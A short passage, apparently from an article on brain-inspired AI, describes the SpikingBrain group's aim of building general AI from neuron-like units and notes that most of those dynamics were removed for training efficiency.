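Some researchers are already pursuing general intelligence this way. Li Guoqi, who leads the SpikingBrain group, told Zhao that he wants to build a new kind of general AI by replacing the simple units of today's models with ones that have rich internal dynamics, like those of real neurons. But his group removed most of those dynamics from SpikingBrain so that it would train efficiently, and its parent model is still better at hard problems. Bostrom's concern would become more pressing if a later version kept the dynamics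 and outperformed conventional models.
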